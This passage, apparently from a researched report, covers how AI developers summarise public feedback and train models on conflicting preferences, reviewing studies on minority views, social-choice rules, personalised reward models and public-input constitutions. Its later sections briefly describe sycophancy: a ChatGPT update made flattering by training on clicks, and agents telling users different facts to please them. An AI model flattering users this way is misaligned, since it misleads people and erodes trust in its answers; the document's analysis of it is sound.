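To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new answers on US tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minority opinions in two ways: by asking people whether their opinion differed from most Americans', and by using software to find answers unlike the others. They also ran the software on the original answers to all ten questions. The table shows how much lower the representativeness score was for minority opinions than for the rest.

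| Minority | Question | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought their opinion was unusual | Tariffs | up to 0.08 |
| | AI | about 0.02 |
| Answers that software found unusual | Tariffs | 0.03 |
| | AI | 0.04 |
| | All ten questions | 0.036 |
| Randomly chosen answers, for comparison | All ten questions | 0.001 |

A shortfall of 0.036 is about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, and one of 0.08 is about 0.6 points. Each model's average shortfall across the ten questions was between 0.031 and 0.040, so switching to a better model would hardly have helped.

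There was less than 10% overlap between the people who felt their opinions were unusual and the people whose answers the software picked out as unusual. One person who felt unusual wrote that they weren't sure about tariffs and that more data was needed, a view many others shared. One answer the software picked out was about using AI to brew kombucha. Leaving kombucha out of a short summary seems reasonable, so even an ideal summary would fall somewhat short on this measure. The scoring model might also underrate how well a summary covers unusual opinions, because it would have seen few similar ones in training.

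A model might also give more weight to the comments it reads first. An earlier abstract of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists this as a risk, but the researchers later had two models summarise 500 or 1,000 answers, compared the scores of answers at different positions in the list, and found no consistent effect. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of political bias in news summaries, found no significant effect of article order in 195 tests on 13 models. These results don't rule out a small effect, but a view's rarity seems to matter much more than its position.

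### Canada's consultation on AI

Some governments already use language models to process public feedback. For its 2025–2026 consultation on AI strategy, Canada collected more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. The department in charge used several language models to classify the responses, had people review the work at several stages, and used the results to draft its report. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compared two of the report's six-sentence summaries with the English responses on the same topics, about 2,500 on education and 2,750 on safety and trust.

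Mahajan had software score how similar each person's response was to the closest of the summary's six sentences. The average scores were 0.51 for education and 0.53 for trust. When Mahajan replaced the six sentences with six randomly chosen responses, the averages rose to 0.57 and 0.58.

A summary can include a person's view and still score low on similarity, because responses from the public resemble each other in style as well as content, while official sentences are more abstract. Mahajan gives the example of summarising "AI will destroy the teaching profession" as "concerns about job displacement".

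Mahajan also reports that the summaries effectively excluded 16.9% and 15.3% of people. Those totals say little about the summaries, because "excluded" means scoring more than one standard deviation below the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of people fall below that line however good the summary is. It is more useful to see who they were. Mahajan had software group similar responses, and some groups fared far worse than others:

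| Group of responses | People | Below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88% |
| Critique of educational technology | 173 | 79% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 1% |
| Workforce skills | 335 | 0% |
| Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0% |

Mahajan concludes that the summaries mainly excluded critics of AI. The two worst-served groups fit this conclusion, but other results do not. Nearly all sceptics about AI in education scored above the line, and half of a group that asked for transparency and regulation did not score above it. The trust summary also included a sentence about strong scepticism.

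People who wrote short responses scored lower even after Mahajan adjusted for other features of their writing. If this happens with feedback on chatbots, people who type slowly or write in a second language could lose influence because they write less.

Of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 fell below the cutoff both times, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Their writing style may have counted against them twice, or they may have expressed distrust of AI in both answers.

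Mahajan also found that only 13% and 18% of the key phrases in the responses appeared in the summaries, while 77% and 83% of the summaries' phrases appeared in the responses. Mahajan considers this inconsistent with good-faith compression. But each set of responses contained more than 2,200 key phrases and each summary contained 30, so any honest summary of that length would leave out most of the phrases.

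The study doesn't show that AI caused the omissions. Officials reviewed the models' work, and there was no summary written without AI for comparison.

### Effects of who wrote the comment

A model may summarise the same argument differently depending on who seems to have written it. *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, a conference abstract about US federal agencies, reports that models infer people's education from their writing style and favour professional language. The abstract describes a study design with 10,000 public comments, but its results come from "initial testing", so they are only weak evidence.

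Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, ran a more careful experiment. They took 182 comments on US environmental rules, added a name and an occupation to each, and had eight models write more than 106,000 summaries. When the writer was described as a street vendor instead of a financial analyst, summaries of the same comment preserved less of its meaning and used simpler language. This happened with every model, to varying degrees. Gender had no effect, and the effects of race were inconsistent.

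Adding spelling and grammar mistakes to comments made almost no difference to how models summarised them. Models did summarise well-written comments differently, but Kim and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the arguments. The mistakes were added at about half the rate that other research found among native speakers, so the more frequent errors of someone still learning English might matter more. The experiment was large enough to detect differences of about 0.04 standard deviations, so even a very consistent effect of occupation could be small.

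Developers could remove occupations from the comments before summarising them, but an occupation sometimes helps explain a comment. The Kenyan trader who asked for shorter replies did so partly because she reads them between customers.

Summaries can also distort what people say about painful experiences. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) used three small open models to summarise the life stories of 154 Black and white Americans. One man had described growing up in Black communities with little positive contact with white people, and a model summarised this as "hatred for white people". By some measures, summaries were less faithful to Black interviewees' stories, but the pattern varied between models.

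Three psychology students read eight of the interviews in full and found that the models' summaries often left out or played down serious events. The summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death, and a summary of another didn't mention the sexual abuse that a woman had described in depth. The most common themes in the summaries were resilience, family and personal growth. The prompt had asked how each person found meaning in life, which may have encouraged these positive themes. The models were small and the students checked only eight interviews, but the omissions are worrying for anyone using summaries to find out whether a chatbot has harmed people.

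Research on dialects is mostly older and about Twitter. *Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter* (Keswani and Celis, 2020) found that common methods of choosing representative posts often under-represented some dialects. *Fair Summarization* (2024) notes that making a summary fairer to different groups can lower its quality. *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (2024) covered only English tweets, mainly because suitable data in other languages didn't exist.

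Nobody seems to have tested whether summaries of comments in several languages represent each language equally well. Mahajan removed the French responses, although French is one of Canada's official languages. A developer could test this by translating a set of comments and randomly varying which views appear in which language. If a complaint appears in the summary less often when it is written in Swahili than in English, the language must be the reason.

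### A test of proportional representation

One way to look for omissions is to search for large groups of people whom the summary represents badly. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for doing this in online deliberations, where participants propose questions for a panel of experts and a moderator picks a few. The method could also work for feedback, because choosing ten questions to stand for hundreds is much like writing a ten-point summary.

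It uses a principle from voting theory called justified representation. If n people comment and the summary has k points, any group of at least n/k people with similar views should have a point that represents them. With 1,000 people and ten points, a group needs 100 members. The audit has four steps:

1. Measure how similar each person's own comment is to every point in the summary. The person's score for the summary is their closest match.
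2. Take one of the original comments and measure how similar it is to everyone's comments.
3. Find the largest group in which every member's score for that comment is higher than any member's score for the summary.
4. Repeat this for all the original comments, then divide the size of the largest group found by n/k.

A summary passes if the result is below 1. Suppose the largest group is 150 people who would all be better represented by "Stop apologising and tell me what to fix" than by anything in the summary. The result is 150/100, or 1.5, so the summary fails. If the largest such group had 40 people, the result would be 0.4 and the summary would pass.

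De and colleagues audited 12 expert panels and also used them to compare AI with human moderators. The averages below come from their results for each panel, and lower numbers are better.

| Source of the questions | Average result | Panels that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' questions chosen at random | 1.25 | 0 |
| Human moderator | 1.10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, typical attempt | 0.82 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 attempts | 0.44 | 12 |
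| Participants' questions chosen by an optimising program | 0.37 | 12 |

GPT-4o's typical attempt did better than the moderator's choice in 10 of the 12 panels, though sometimes only slightly. In three panels, the moderator's choice was less representative than a typical random one. Human summarisers therefore also leave people out, so a developer who distrusts automated summaries can't assume a hurried employee would do better.

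The results probably overstate how well the two best methods did, because the researchers used the same measure to choose the questions and to judge them. Most moderators presumably also cared whether the experts could give an interesting answer. But the program's choices still passed when the researchers measured similarity with different software. The choices were also real questions from participants, so people could recognise their own words.

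Eight of the panels were in the US, and the other four brought together people from several countries, including Brazil, Germany, India and Nigeria. GPT-4o's typical result was worse for the international panels, averaging 0.96 compared with 0.75 for the US panels. Language could be one reason, but the international panels also had several times as many questions to condense.

A summary can pass the audit and still leave out the views of a small minority. Twenty people out of 1,000 are entitled to a point only if the summary has at least 50 points. The audit also depends on software that measures how similar statements are, which may treat "I want more sympathy" and "I want less sympathy" as close matches because they share a subject. A vague sentence about tone could then seem to represent both groups. De and colleagues suggest asking participants whether the chosen questions represent them,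 which would reveal such mistakes.

### Counts, links and checks by participants

Adding numbers is an easy way to improve a summary. "About 200 of 1,000 people wanted blunter replies" is only slightly longer than "some people preferred directness" and much harder to misread. The accuracy of these numbers depends on how well the responses were coded, so the developer should correct them for known errors in each language and give a range.

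Polis gets more reliable counts without a model by letting people vote on each other's statements. But in large discussions most people vote on fewer than 100 of the thousands of statements, so a statement's count depends on who happened to see it.

Links from each summary sentence to the original comments let readers check the wording and see what "some people" meant. Links alone don't reveal omissions, so the developer also needs a list of the comments that no sentence represents. Small and colleagues proposed having a model score how well a summary represents each comment, then showing the worst-represented ones to a human editor. The editor could then read more efficiently by concentrating on what the summary missed. However, links also increase the privacy risk for members of small groups.

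Writing a separate summary for each country or language can preserve views that are rare overall but common in one place. Suppose the 20 people with the 2% view all belong to a group of 100. They make up 20% of that group, so the view is almost certain to survive in batches of 50. This doesn't help if the 20 people are spread evenly across groups, or if the developer never recorded the characteristic they share.

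Comments can be sorted by group without telling the model which group it is summarising, and it is probably better not to tell it. When Subbiah and colleagues added each interviewee's race and gender to the prompt but kept the interviews the same, all three models became less likely to identify themes such as self-awareness or personal growth in Black men's stories.

The people who wrote the comments can also check the summary. Small and colleagues planned to show Polis participants short summaries and use their corrections to improve the model. Mahajan built a tool that produces pages where people can see whether a summary represents their response. Neither paper tests whether this makes summaries more representative, but DeliberationBank shows that thousands of people can rate summaries from their own perspective.

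But people may approve of a bad summary, just as Wu's participants defended choices they had never made. It is therefore better to ask them "What did you say that is missing here?" than "Is this accurate?" A developer could also show some people a version with their main point removed. If only half of them notice, the real summary may leave out about twice as many main points as people report.

The people who return to check a summary may be the ones who felt most comfortable in the study. The developer should compare response rates between groups and pay people to check summaries, as for any other annotation work.

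### When a summary is enough

A summary is good enough when later work will catch its mistakes. A developer can use one to choose which complaints to investigate first, to draft labels for coding, or to find new candidate responses for people to compare. If the summary misses a good idea, the developer loses an opportunity but doesn't misrepresent anyone. A summary can also support a claim that a view is common if it comes with a count and a few people have checked the coding.

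Researchers need the original answers to claim that a view is rare or absent, because summaries are least reliable about rare views. To compare countries, they also need the original comments in each language, so that native speakers can measure the coding errors. Developers who train on the feedback should keep each person's choices and comments linked to that person, because a summary can't show whether the people who wanted bluntness also wanted shorter replies.

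A person should read every report of serious harm, even if there are only a few. If 20 of 1,000 people (2%) write that a chatbot told them to stop taking their medicine, someone should read all 20 comments.

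## Training an agent on feedback from people who disagree

Once a developer has linked each person's choices and comments to that person, it still has to decide what to train on when people want different things. The four main designs are to fit one reward model to everyone's choices, fit a model that also estimates how much opinions vary, fit a separate reward for each person or group, or turn public input into written rules. Each design settles disagreements in its own way, even if nobody at the company deliberately chose how.

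### The average and the worst-off group

Suppose group 1 makes up 80% of an agent's users and group 2 the other 20%. Under policy A, the agent always gives the panicking presenter the sympathetic reply. Under policy C, it compromises with one kind sentence followed by blunt advice.

| | Group 1 satisfied | Group 2 satisfied | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 10% |
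| Policy C | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A developer who maximises the average picks A. Averaging gives equal weight to each satisfied person in either group, so small gains for many people can outweigh a large loss for a few. A developer who protects the worst-off group picks C, accepting a loss of 20 points in group 1 for a gain of 60 points in a group a quarter of its size.

Nash welfare, which multiplies people's satisfaction instead of adding it, lies between these rules. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but the first has the higher product (2 × 2 against 3 × 1). Weighted by group size, Nash welfare is 0.58 for policy A and 0.70 for policy C, so it also favours C.

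The average favours A only while group 2 is less than 25% of users. A survey of 200 people that put group 2 at 20% would have a margin of error of over five points, so it couldn't establish that the true share was below 25%. The worst-off rule would reject A in favour of a policy that satisfied 60% of group 1 and 15% of group 2, although the average would fall to 51%. The rule is also sensitive to sampling error. If 20 groups were all 70% satisfied and the developer surveyed 100 people in each, the lowest result would typically be about 61%, and the developer would start making changes for a group that was actually as satisfied as the others.

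To apply any of these rules, a developer has to ask people separately whether they find each reply acceptable, and most preference datasets lack this data.

### Pooled comparisons as an election

A developer who pools everyone's comparisons is in effect using a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, defined here as the average probability that an annotator prefers a response to another candidate.

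Training on people's comparisons can fail to maximise average satisfaction, because a comparison counts the same however much the annotator cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for US college applicants. Most of the applicants come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these applicants make up 80% of the total and each loses one point of satisfaction from seeing the information, while each of the other 20% gains ten. Including it raises average satisfaction by 1.2 points, but 80% of the choices go against it, so training leads the chatbot to leave the grant out. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to strong feelings could make the agent cater to extremists.

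Borda count also depends on which candidates the developer included. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer a sympathetic reply to a blunt one, so the sympathetic reply wins. The developer then adds a second blunt reply that everyone finds slightly worse than the first. The sympathetic reply still beats each blunt one 55% of the time, for a Borda count of 0.55. The original blunt reply beats the sympathetic one 45% of the time and the new blunt one 100% of the time, for a count of 0.725, so it now wins even though nobody's opinion has changed. This could easily happen in practice, since models produce many near-copies of their default replies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, though someone still has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as copies.

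Real reward models have to generalise from a response's features, so they can also rank a response above one that every annotator prefers to it. Because the same parameters have to fit all the comparisons, a large number of comparisons decided by length, for example, can outweigh a unanimous preference based on something else.

Majorities can also contradict each other. One majority may prefer a sympathetic reply to a mixed one, another the mixed reply to a blunt one, and a third the blunt reply to the sympathetic one, even though each annotator is consistent. Any single ranking then overrides one of these majorities. Nash learning from human feedback avoids the ranking by training the agent to do at least as well as any rival agent in direct comparisons. In a cycle like this one, the agent learns to vary its replies. But if one reply beats every other by majority vote, the unconstrained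 method gives that reply every time, which does little for the minority.

The most important result for collecting feedback is Halpern and colleagues' finding that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover what kinds of people there are and how common each kind is. If a population splits 50–50 on a single comparison, everyone may be indifferent, or two halves may want opposite things. Asking each person a second, closely related comparison distinguishes these cases, because indifferent people will give matching answers about half the time, while people with firm views will nearly always match. A developer who knew how common each kind of person was could then apply any welfare rule.

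### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In the simplest version, it estimates an average score μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the probability of a choice becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(z) is the share of the area under a bell curve that lies to the left of z. Training works as before. The method needs only ordinary comparisons, with no record of who made them, so a developer can try it on existing data.

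A model that estimates both the average and the spread of people's scores for each response needs varied comparisons. If 74% of people choose response A over response B, the average scores could be 0.64 apart with a combined spread of 1, or 6.4 apart with a combined spread of 10. The model can only distinguish these cases using comparisons with other responses.

To test the method, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without giving the model the criterion used for each pair. They then measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so the model had detected the mixture. However, this mixture came from two instructions, and differences between cultures may be much less clear-cut.

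A wide spread doesn't show who disagrees, and one person's inconsistent answers can widen the spread as much as a real conflict between groups. The spread is most useful for choosing which prompts to interview people about. Developers can also penalise responses with a wide spread, which would favour the compromise reply to the presenter. But this penalty might stop an agent from ever offering a religious reply to someone who is grieving, since opinions on such replies would vary a lot.

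### Personal and group reward models

If the developer knows who made each choice, it can fit a reward for each person. Fitting a whole model to one person's few answers would fail, so most methods share nearly everything between people. In the low-rank form, a person's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions:

r_i(x) = w_i1 R_1(x) + w_i2 R_2(x) + … + w_iB R_B(x)

Here r_i(x) is person i's reward for response x, R_1 to R_B are the shared functions, and the w's are that person's weights. Suppose there are two shared functions, one for warmth and one for specific advice. The sympathetic reply scores 4 for warmth and 1 for advice, and the blunt reply scores 1 and 4.

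| | Weights (warmth, advice) | Sympathetic reply | Blunt reply | Chance of choosing sympathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 92% |
| Person 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 8% |
| Person 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |

In practice the computer learns the shared functions from the data, and they have no names like "warmth". *LoRe* (2025) learns them together with the weights of everyone in the training data. For a new person, it keeps the functions fixed and fits only that person's weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) divides the model similarly, with far more shared parameters than personal ones. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies the idea to the changes training makes to the network.

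*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) estimates a new person's weights with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. It asks the person to compare one pair of responses at a time, choosing each pair based on how uncertain the weights still are. The paper tested this with different numbers of answers per person, including on PRISM's real annotators. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) replaces the fitting with a trained network that estimates the weights directly from a small set of answers.

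The more varied people are, the more answers a new person must give. If there are 16 equally common kinds of people, identifying which kind someone is takes four bits of information. Someone who picks their usual favourite 90% of the time supplies at most 0.53 bits per answer, so they would have to give about eight answers even if the questions were ideal, compared with two if there were only two kinds of people. It is cheap to pay an annotator for eight answers, but that is a lot to ask of a new user who just wants help with a speech.

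Existing datasets contain little feedback from each person for training a personal model. PRISM's six conversations per person give at most 36 pairs of opening replies. Personal models also help little when people largely agree, as they did in the dialogue experiment about a self-driving car.

Collecting more answers from a person can't make up for a missing shared function. *LoRe*, for instance, requires each person's weights to be zero or positive and to add up to one. Someone who dislikes warmth therefore can't have a negative weight for it, and the model will predict their preferences wrongly unless another shared function captures that dislike. Such a function is unlikely to exist if nobody like them was among the original annotators, so personalisation still depends on recruiting a wide range of annotators.

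Group reward models need less feedback from each person than individual ones do. A developer sorts annotators by background or by their pattern of choices and fits one reward model to each group, but that model reflects the group's average preferences rather than each member's own. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no groups. It uses a small set of reward models, fitted so that the share of models scoring one response above another matches the share of annotators who preferred it.

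The developer then has to decide which reward to use for each user. Choosing at random preserves variety but can satisfy fewer people. If the blunt reply satisfies 10% of group 1 and 90% of group 2, and the agent gives it to a random fifth of users, average satisfaction falls from 74% to 64%, because most of the people who get it are in group 1. Showing both replies, or asking users what they want, avoids this loss.

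### Whose opinions trained models reflect

Developers have usually trained one model for everyone, and the opinions it expresses have shifted without anyone deciding they should. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared small open models before and after the training that turned them into chatbots. They gave the models 245 questions from international surveys and measured how closely the answers matched those of people in seven countries. The table shows how much closer, in percentage points, Meta's Llama 2 was to US opinion than to opinion in three of the other countries.

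| US compared with | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other models moved in the same direction. There was little change compared with Germany, Australia and Brazil. Ryan and colleagues also had models guess a secret word from transcripts of a game. Training improved their guesses for US, Indian and Nigerian English, but by far the most for US English. One gap between US and Indian English grew from about one percentage point to 17. However, training meant for English speakers often improved reading comprehension in other languages, probably because 13% of one training set was accidentally in other languages.

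The study can't show that American annotators caused the shift in opinions, because only Llama's preference data came from people. GPT-4 supplied the preferences for the other three chatbots. Most of the dialect gap also appeared during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. In a test with opinionated Reddit questions about countries, one reward model rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the US on average, yet the chatbot trained with it didn't seem to pick up that bias. Developers therefore need to test the finished agent as well as the reward model.

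These are old, small models, and nobody seems to have repeated the before-and-after comparison on current ones. The 21 models tested for Community Alignment lean secular and self-expressive, which is consistent with Ryan and colleagues' results but doesn't separate the effect of preference training from everything else. The same project also trained models towards traditional values, so training can move models in either direction.

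### Written rules from public input

A developer can also state the direction openly by writing a list of principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model uses this list, called a constitution, to compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains the agent on the model's choices. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked the public to supply the principles.

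The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, balanced on age, gender, income and region but not race, and left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes in all. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that this training couldn't meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which left 275 statements.

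Software sorted the voters into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' probabilities of agreeing. A statement with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.77, while one with 98% and 60% scores 0.59. They set the cut-off at about 0.72 so that the public constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own. By the same measure, policy A from the earlier table would score 0.09 and policy C would score 0.49.

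*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The multiplication answers part of the objection, because a statement can't succeed with only the larger group's support. But it protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough from others to form their own group. For example, 20 objectors inside a group of 400 lower its agreement by only five percentage points.

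Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same, so their comparison is the cleanest evidence that public input can change an agent. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but the public one placed more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, and did equally well at maths and general knowledge. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

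The public's model matched Americans' political opinions two to three percentage points less well for every group from very conservative to very liberal, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality. People may want a chatbot to stay out of arguments in which they take sides themselves. Matching survey answers, the measure Ryan and colleagues used, is therefore a poor test of whether an agent behaves as people want.

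Written rules are easy to read and debate, but it is harder to know whether the agent follows them. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle. The constitution also didn't say what to do when principles conflict, so the model had to choose between them when, for example, it couldn't be both friendly and objective.

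### OpenAI's public-input exercise

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares people's views with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, each ranked four responses per prompt for between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. All had to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

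This figure is hard to interpret because the ranking model had also learned from human preferences, and some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec. The disagreements, which are more informative, clustered around political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review.

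One change clarified that the models may write political content for a broad audience. The version OpenAI (2025) published in October allows this on any topic, provided the content doesn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), participants also supported political content tailored to individuals, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of mass targeting, and erotica for consenting adults, which it postponed. The October version still restricts both.

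So the public had influence, but mainly where OpenAI already more or less agreed. The company could reasonably defend this, because participants ranked the replies to each prompt in isolation and had no reason to consider what would happen if millions of people received political messages written just for them. But OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it reported changes to a document without measuring how they affected a model's behaviour. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

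A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used the reasons behind the rankings. It released about 15,000 criteria, many of them written by participants, for judging replies to 986 of the prompts. A shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt. The full list for a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal includes both a request to avoid religious commentary and a request to explain the Islamic context, and the shorter version drops both.

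To test the criteria, 982 people ranked new responses. Individuals preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria only a little over 60% of the time, but the scores matched the crowd's average ordering on about 75% of pairs. The short list of criteria did as well as the full one. However, a test against the average can't detect the loss of a view that only a few people held, and Hitzig and colleagues say that the short list often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

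### Adapting to each culture or holding common standards

The best argument for adapting is that a single default isn't neutral. Someone wrote it or trained it, and Ryan and colleagues' results suggest which countries it may come to favor. Adapting can also satisfy more people. In the earlier example, giving each group its preferred reply would satisfy 90% of people instead of 74%.

That gain comes from knowing what each person wants, which nationality often predicts poorly. If group 2 is a minority in every country, even if a large one in some, an agent that adapts to each country's majority gives everyone the same reply as before. Where national majorities differ, such an agent treats each user as a typical citizen. For example, a Senegalese student who asks about the economics of polygyny may not want a paragraph on Islam. An agent that adapts to what people tell it about themselves is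 much less likely to stereotype them.

Some standards have to hold everywhere because other people bear the consequences. One of the CoVal prompts came from an imaginary manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants on balance opposed helping, but a personal reward model trained on that manager's clicks would learn to favor helping. Similarly, if most people in a country want an agent to insult a minority, adapting to the national culture means siding with the majority against people who belong to that culture too.

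The objection to common standards is that somebody has to choose them, and so far American companies have mostly done so, with input from people who read English. This is a good reason to keep the list of standards short and to consult more widely about what goes on it, but not to abandon it, since an agent without a list would still act on somebody's preferences.

Adapting to individuals also risks flattery. A reward model that predicts what a person will like also predicts what they will enjoy hearing about their own opinions, and OpenAI has linked one flattering update of ChatGPT to training on users' clicks. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and they note calls to limit it. The Model Spec sets one such limit. If a father of two asks the chatbot to change his mind about a candidate, it may give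 general arguments and information on subjects he cares about, but it may not tailor its persuasion to him, partly because anyone could pose as the person they hoped to manipulate.

A developer could let the agent's tone, language and level of detail vary between users, but keep facts and protections for other people fixed. To check for flattery, the developer could ask the agent the same factual question under the reward weights of two users with opposite politics. The answers may differ in warmth or length, but if the agent tells one user that a vaccine is safe and the other that it isn't, it has adapted too far. This approach doesn't settle cases such as advice about a wife's duties, which involves both the user's culture and another person's interests.
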